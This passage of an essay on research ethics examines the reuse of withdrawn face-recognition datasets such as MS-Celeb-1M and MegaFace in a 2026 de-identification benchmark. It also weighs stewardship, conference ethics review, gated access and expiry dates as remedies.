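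There are good reasons to keep some access to withdrawn data. Crawford and Paglen, who put on the exhibition that included the JAFFE photographs, argue that researchers need to be able to study datasets that shaped systems in everyday use. Dulhanty and Wong used a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal to test whether training a model on people makes them easier to recognise. They needed a realistic model and a list of the people it had trained on, and they explained their decision in their paper. A closed archive for audits like theirs would be much safer than a public download.

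### Reuse in a 2026 benchmark

Wei and colleagues' benchmark for testing face de-identification draws on MegaFace, MS1MV2 (a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M), and two large web collections, WebFace42M and Glint360K. The researchers acknowledge the lack of consent and note that MS-Celeb-1M in particular has drawn criticism.

The benchmark's developers argue that all four licences permit research and further processing, and that none forbids publishing lists of files. They therefore released scripts, file names and code numbers for the people selected, but no pictures or face templates. The accompanying terms allow research only, and the documentation says the benchmark is not for training recognisers or identifying anyone. People can also ask to be removed.

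#### What the licences settle

The argument about file lists is reasonable, because a list of names and numbers shows nobody's face. The pictures it refers to are a bigger problem. MS-Celeb-1M's licence forbade people to distribute derivatives, so whoever released MS1MV2 seems to have had no right to do so, even with a research-only label.

The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, but the dataset's terms don't require researchers to delete existing copies. Under those terms, the university can end a researcher's access at any time, and researchers can share the data with colleagues who accept the same conditions. A team with an old copy can therefore argue that it still has permission.

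Wei and colleagues expect new users to get the pictures from the original providers. The university no longer gives out MegaFace, so anyone without a copy would have to find one elsewhere. The benchmark may therefore increase demand for the withdrawn data.

The offer of removal has a common weakness, which is that people can't look themselves up. The code numbers mean nothing without the source datasets, though this also protects people from being identified by strangers.

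#### Whether the reuse was justified

There is a serious case for this reuse. The researchers wanted to know which methods hide a face, and their finding that most do not could protect many people. The pictures were already circulating, and leaving them out of one more study would not have stopped that.

Much the same could be said of almost any use of a withdrawn dataset, however, and every new benchmark gives other researchers a reason to keep their copies. It also matters whether the study needed these particular pictures. Dulhanty and Wong had to test people from a known model's training data, but Wei and colleagues needed only clear, varied faces, because their privacy score compares each altered picture with its original.

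They could probably have used FHIBE, if its terms allow this kind of alteration. It has 1,981 people, all of whom agreed to take part, compared with 2,069 in their benchmark. It has about a tenth as many pictures, but 10,318 is still enough to test a method that hides 93% of faces with a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point, or somewhat more because many pictures show the same people. The case for using the withdrawn sets is therefore weaker here than it was for Dulhanty and Wong in 2020, when FHIBE did not exist.

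### Stewardship, gated access and expiry dates

Peng and colleagues propose that curators look after a dataset for as long as people use it, which they call stewarding. The licence would specify whether its limits apply to models trained on the data. People would need permission to make a derivative unless the curator had approved that type in advance. If the curator withdrew the dataset, a notice explaining why would appear wherever copies remained.

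Enforcing a dataset's withdrawal would require much better records, because a reviewer can hardly enforce it without knowing which data a paper used. None of the 38 datasets in the study had a permanent identifier of the kind that journal articles have, and none was in a shared repository. Of 60 papers the researchers checked, only six said where to find the data. For another 42, the researchers could not work out exactly which dataset the paper referred to.

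Curators told Peng and colleagues that they already get too little credit for building datasets, and that a duty of stewardship could discourage people from building them. This is a fair objection to making one researcher responsible for a dataset for decades. Microsoft said the person who ran its site had left, which is a good reason to give the duty to an institution instead.

#### Conferences

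Conferences can act even when a curator has lost control of a dataset. In 2020 a reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, noticed that a submission relied heavily on DukeMTMC. The conference's ethics panel recommended that no accepted paper use the dataset, according to NeurIPS's *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020). One ethics reviewer wrote that "the fact that others use the dataset uncritically does not make it appropriate". Because of the panel's recommendation, the area chair, who oversees the reviews, recommended a conditional acceptance, which NeurIPS (2020) describes as rare and reserved for papers with ethical issues.

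This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because researchers need to publish and conferences can reject their papers. It applies to derivatives as easily as to originals, as long as researchers say which dataset they used. It has little effect on companies that don't publish.

#### Gated access

Gated access requires people to apply for a dataset, so the curator at least knows who has it. MegaFace had a weak version of this, in which researchers had to request access and accept the university's terms. According to *MegaFace Dataset*, records later showed that requests had come from Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, among others.

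The university therefore had a list of people to contact when it withdrew the dataset, but no clause requiring them to delete it. Sony included such a clause for FHIBE. Even with such a clause, a curator depends on recipients to comply, and UK Biobank is still waiting for about 700 institutions to confirm that they deleted its data. Checking applicants before they download anything is more useful than following up with them afterwards.

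#### Expiry dates

An expiry date would end a dataset's use without anyone having to expose a scandal or admit a mistake. Sony, for example, has promised to keep each person's data in FHIBE for no more than 20 years. A date is also easy to copy into the terms of every derivative, and researchers who know when a benchmark will expire can prepare a replacement.

An expiry date on a dataset would not stop someone who ignores it, just as MS-Celeb-1M's ban on distributing derivatives did not stop people from making and sharing them. But a conference could check the date far more easily than it could investigate how the dataset was collected, and could reject papers that used the data after that date.
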